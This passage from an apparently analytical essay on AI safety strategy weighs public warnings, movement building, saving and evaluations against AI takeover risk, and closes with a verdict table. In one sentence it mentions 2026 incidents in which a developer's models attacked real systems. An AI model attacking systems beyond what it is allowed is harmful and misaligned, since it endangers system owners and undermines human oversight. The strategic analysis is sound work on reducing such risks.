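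The response to later warnings was less encouraging. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was important to stay ahead. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw the calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) went further and accused the American companies of trying to preserve their market dominance.

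The warnings may not have made the rivalry worse. American politicians were concerned about China long before September, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons for interpreting American proposals this way. But the episode shows that people can treat a warning meant to encourage cooperation as a move in a competition. Such warnings could raise or lower takeover risk, depending on whether governments respond by racing or negotiating.

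Deciding how strongly to word a warning is also a dilemma. Nate Soares called the employees' statement decent but said that it played down the danger. Cautious wording may suggest that ordinary oversight will be enough. But a blunter statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and if no catastrophe followed, people might pay less attention to the next warning.

Movement building has similar effects over a longer period. A larger movement can supply researchers, money and political support. It can also convince investors and governments that AI is important enough to race for, and some of its recruits will go on to speed up AI development. I know of no good estimate of whether the helpful or the harmful effects are larger.

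### Low-profile research and saving

Some people respond to all this doubt by building capacity, which means putting themselves, or others with similar values, in a better position to do good later. Movement building is a conspicuous form of this. Quieter forms include saving money, getting to know a few people in influential positions, and doing research but sharing it selectively. These quieter forms are less likely to start a race or provoke a backlash, and the people who eventually act should know more than anyone does now.

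If a donor can earn 5 per cent a year above inflation and expects research to make each pound twice as effective in five years, saving until then does more good than giving now, unless the chance that the important decisions will have been made by then is above 61 per cent. That chance is higher if AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues note that the survey median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in a previous survey. Saving for 20 years therefore depends on a long timeline, whereas RAND's recommended investments are meant to be useful whether the timeline is long or short.

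Waiting could also help people who don't know whether an action will do more good than harm. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. Acting now has an expected value of zero. If five years of research could predict which it will do with 80 per cent accuracy, waiting and then acting only on a favourable result would be worth 3 units on average. The 2026 incidents show that such learning is sometimes possible, since two months of investigation changed Anthropic's view of why its models had attacked real systems.

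Investigators could rerun the models to look for evidence of what had gone wrong, but this research may never reveal an action's total long-run effect, because nobody can rerun the next thousand years. DiGiovanni also argues that even quiet preparation has side effects. A donor who saves might persuade others to save money they would have spent on something urgent, and research into one kind of project might distract from a better one. In a small field, even a few people's choices may matter a lot. If the later donors act on a mistaken view, having twice as much money would double the harm.

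Low-profile work therefore avoids some of the clearest ways to backfire, but it is still uncertain what people will eventually do with its results. It prevents little harm in the near term because it is meant to help later.

### Verdicts at three levels

In the table below, "pass" means the evidence supports a benefit across the main models considered for that action, and "conditional" means that whether the effect is good or bad depends on the stated condition. "Not shown" means nobody has given adequate grounds for thinking the action's total effect is positive. This doesn't imply that the action is harmful.

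Three kinds of action pass the robustness test for near-term harms, although evaluations pass only when properly isolated. None passes unconditionally for takeover risk, because the result depends on how developers and governments react. For total long-run value, the result also depends on whether preventing takeover improves the far future, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does nothing to settle that question.

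| Action | Near-term harms | Risk of AI takeover | Total long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Pass | Conditional: developers must not use up the extra safety by taking bigger risks | Not shown: depends on who controls the safer systems |
| Capability evaluations | Pass, if tests are well isolated | Conditional: someone must act on bad results and not rely too much on good ones | Not shown: depends on which developers the tests hold back |
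| Pause by one careful company | Unclear | Conditional: the company must keep enough of its lead | Not shown: depends on who moves ahead |
| Verified pause by all leading developers | Unclear: fewer accidents, but later benefits | Conditional: safety research must progress and inspectors must detect cheating | Not shown: depends on who enforces the pause and how it ends |
| Disclosure of incidents and decision-making | Pass | Conditional: others must respond with more care, not less | Not shown: effects on later holders of power are unknown |
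| Public warnings and movement building | Unclear | Unclear: governments may cooperate or race | Not shown: depends on which policies the movement brings about |
| Low-profile research and saving | Little effect | Conditional: there must be time to use what people save and learn | Not shown: depends on what later people do |
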